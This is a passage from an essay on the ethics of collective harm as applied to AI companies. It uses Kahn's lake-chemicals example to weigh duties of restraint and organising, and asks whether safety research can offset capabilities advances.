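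This is plausible for the hikers, who did nothing to make the stranger ill, but less so for a company that would be adding to the danger. Hindriks accepts that, as far as the climate is concerned, drivers may go on driving for fun if too few others will stop, though he allows that they might have other reasons to stop. But his reasoning also seems to apply to Nefsky's gunman, who can't save his victim by holding his fire, so there must be some other reason for him not to fire.

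A company also can't just assume that its rivals are firmly unwilling to help. Hindriks distinguishes people who are from those who could be persuaded, and he thinks we can have a duty to *mobilise* the second group. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails in November. That is some evidence that OpenAI could be persuaded, but little evidence about developers in other countries.

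### Restraint and organising

People who are willing to help prevent a harm still need to know which of them should hold back. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2024) describes a case in which 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Any amounts of the three chemicals together produce a gas that kills six people. One person from each group is enough to cause the deaths, so there are 24,000 minimal harmful sets. But there are only three minimal sets of people who could prevent the deaths by holding back: everyone with A, everyone with B or everyone with C.

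Kahn objects that asking only the 20 people with chemical A to stop would be unfair, even though they are the smallest preventing set, because the others have done much the same thing. It is also unreliable, because it fails if even one of the 20 doesn't comply. If each person has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. Asking all 90 people to stop gives a 56% chance that everyone in at least one group complies.

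Even 56% is not very reassuring, and Kahn thinks people's main duty is to organise to create or reform institutions, usually governments, that can prevent such harms. A government can choose one workable plan, share the burden fairly and penalise defectors, so people have more reason to expect others to comply. But organising takes time, so if serious harm is close and restraint could still help prevent it, people also have a duty of restraint in the meantime.

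Developers have begun to organise, at least in public. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei argued in a November essay that only a law could get companies in general to comply. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on superintelligence. Amodei also wants an agreement with China, though he recognises that a government might secretly break one. On Kahn's view, calling for a law doesn't excuse a company from restraint if the danger is already close, but the company may only have to help organise if the danger is still distant.

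### Can safety work offset a capabilities advance?

Anthropic advances AI capabilities and also does safety research, so it might hope to offset the first with the second. This can work in the lake example. If A adds 6 units and filters out 6 before the fish are in danger, A has added nothing to the total, but filtering the water after the fish have died offsets nothing.

Capabilities and safety have no common unit like this, but we could try to compare their effects on risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without a certain firm. The firm's advances add two percentage points and its safety work removes three, leaving 9%. If the firm can't do the safety work without the advances, the safety work is a good defence of them, because everybody is safer. But suppose the firm could stay slightly behind the leaders, add nothing to the risk and still do enough safety work to remove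 two points. The chance would then be 8%, so the firm can't use its safety work to justify advancing the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices can change the size of the risks. Anthropic hopes to improve other companies' choices by showing that safer practices also attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI also leads others to race, and says Amodei admits that a company can spread good practices from second place. If that is right, much of the safety benefit doesn't depend on the advances that are supposed to make it possible.

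Under the NESS test, the firm is a cause of any catastrophe its own model brings about, however many other disasters its research prevented. Preventing those disasters can affect whether the firm was justified in taking the risk, and therefore whether it is to blame.

UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. An engineer who moves stops making new capabilities advances that she would need to offset. But her earlier advances may still be in use, and her safety work can't remove them from the models built on them. That work may be a way of making up for them, like Coxon's promise about his shares.
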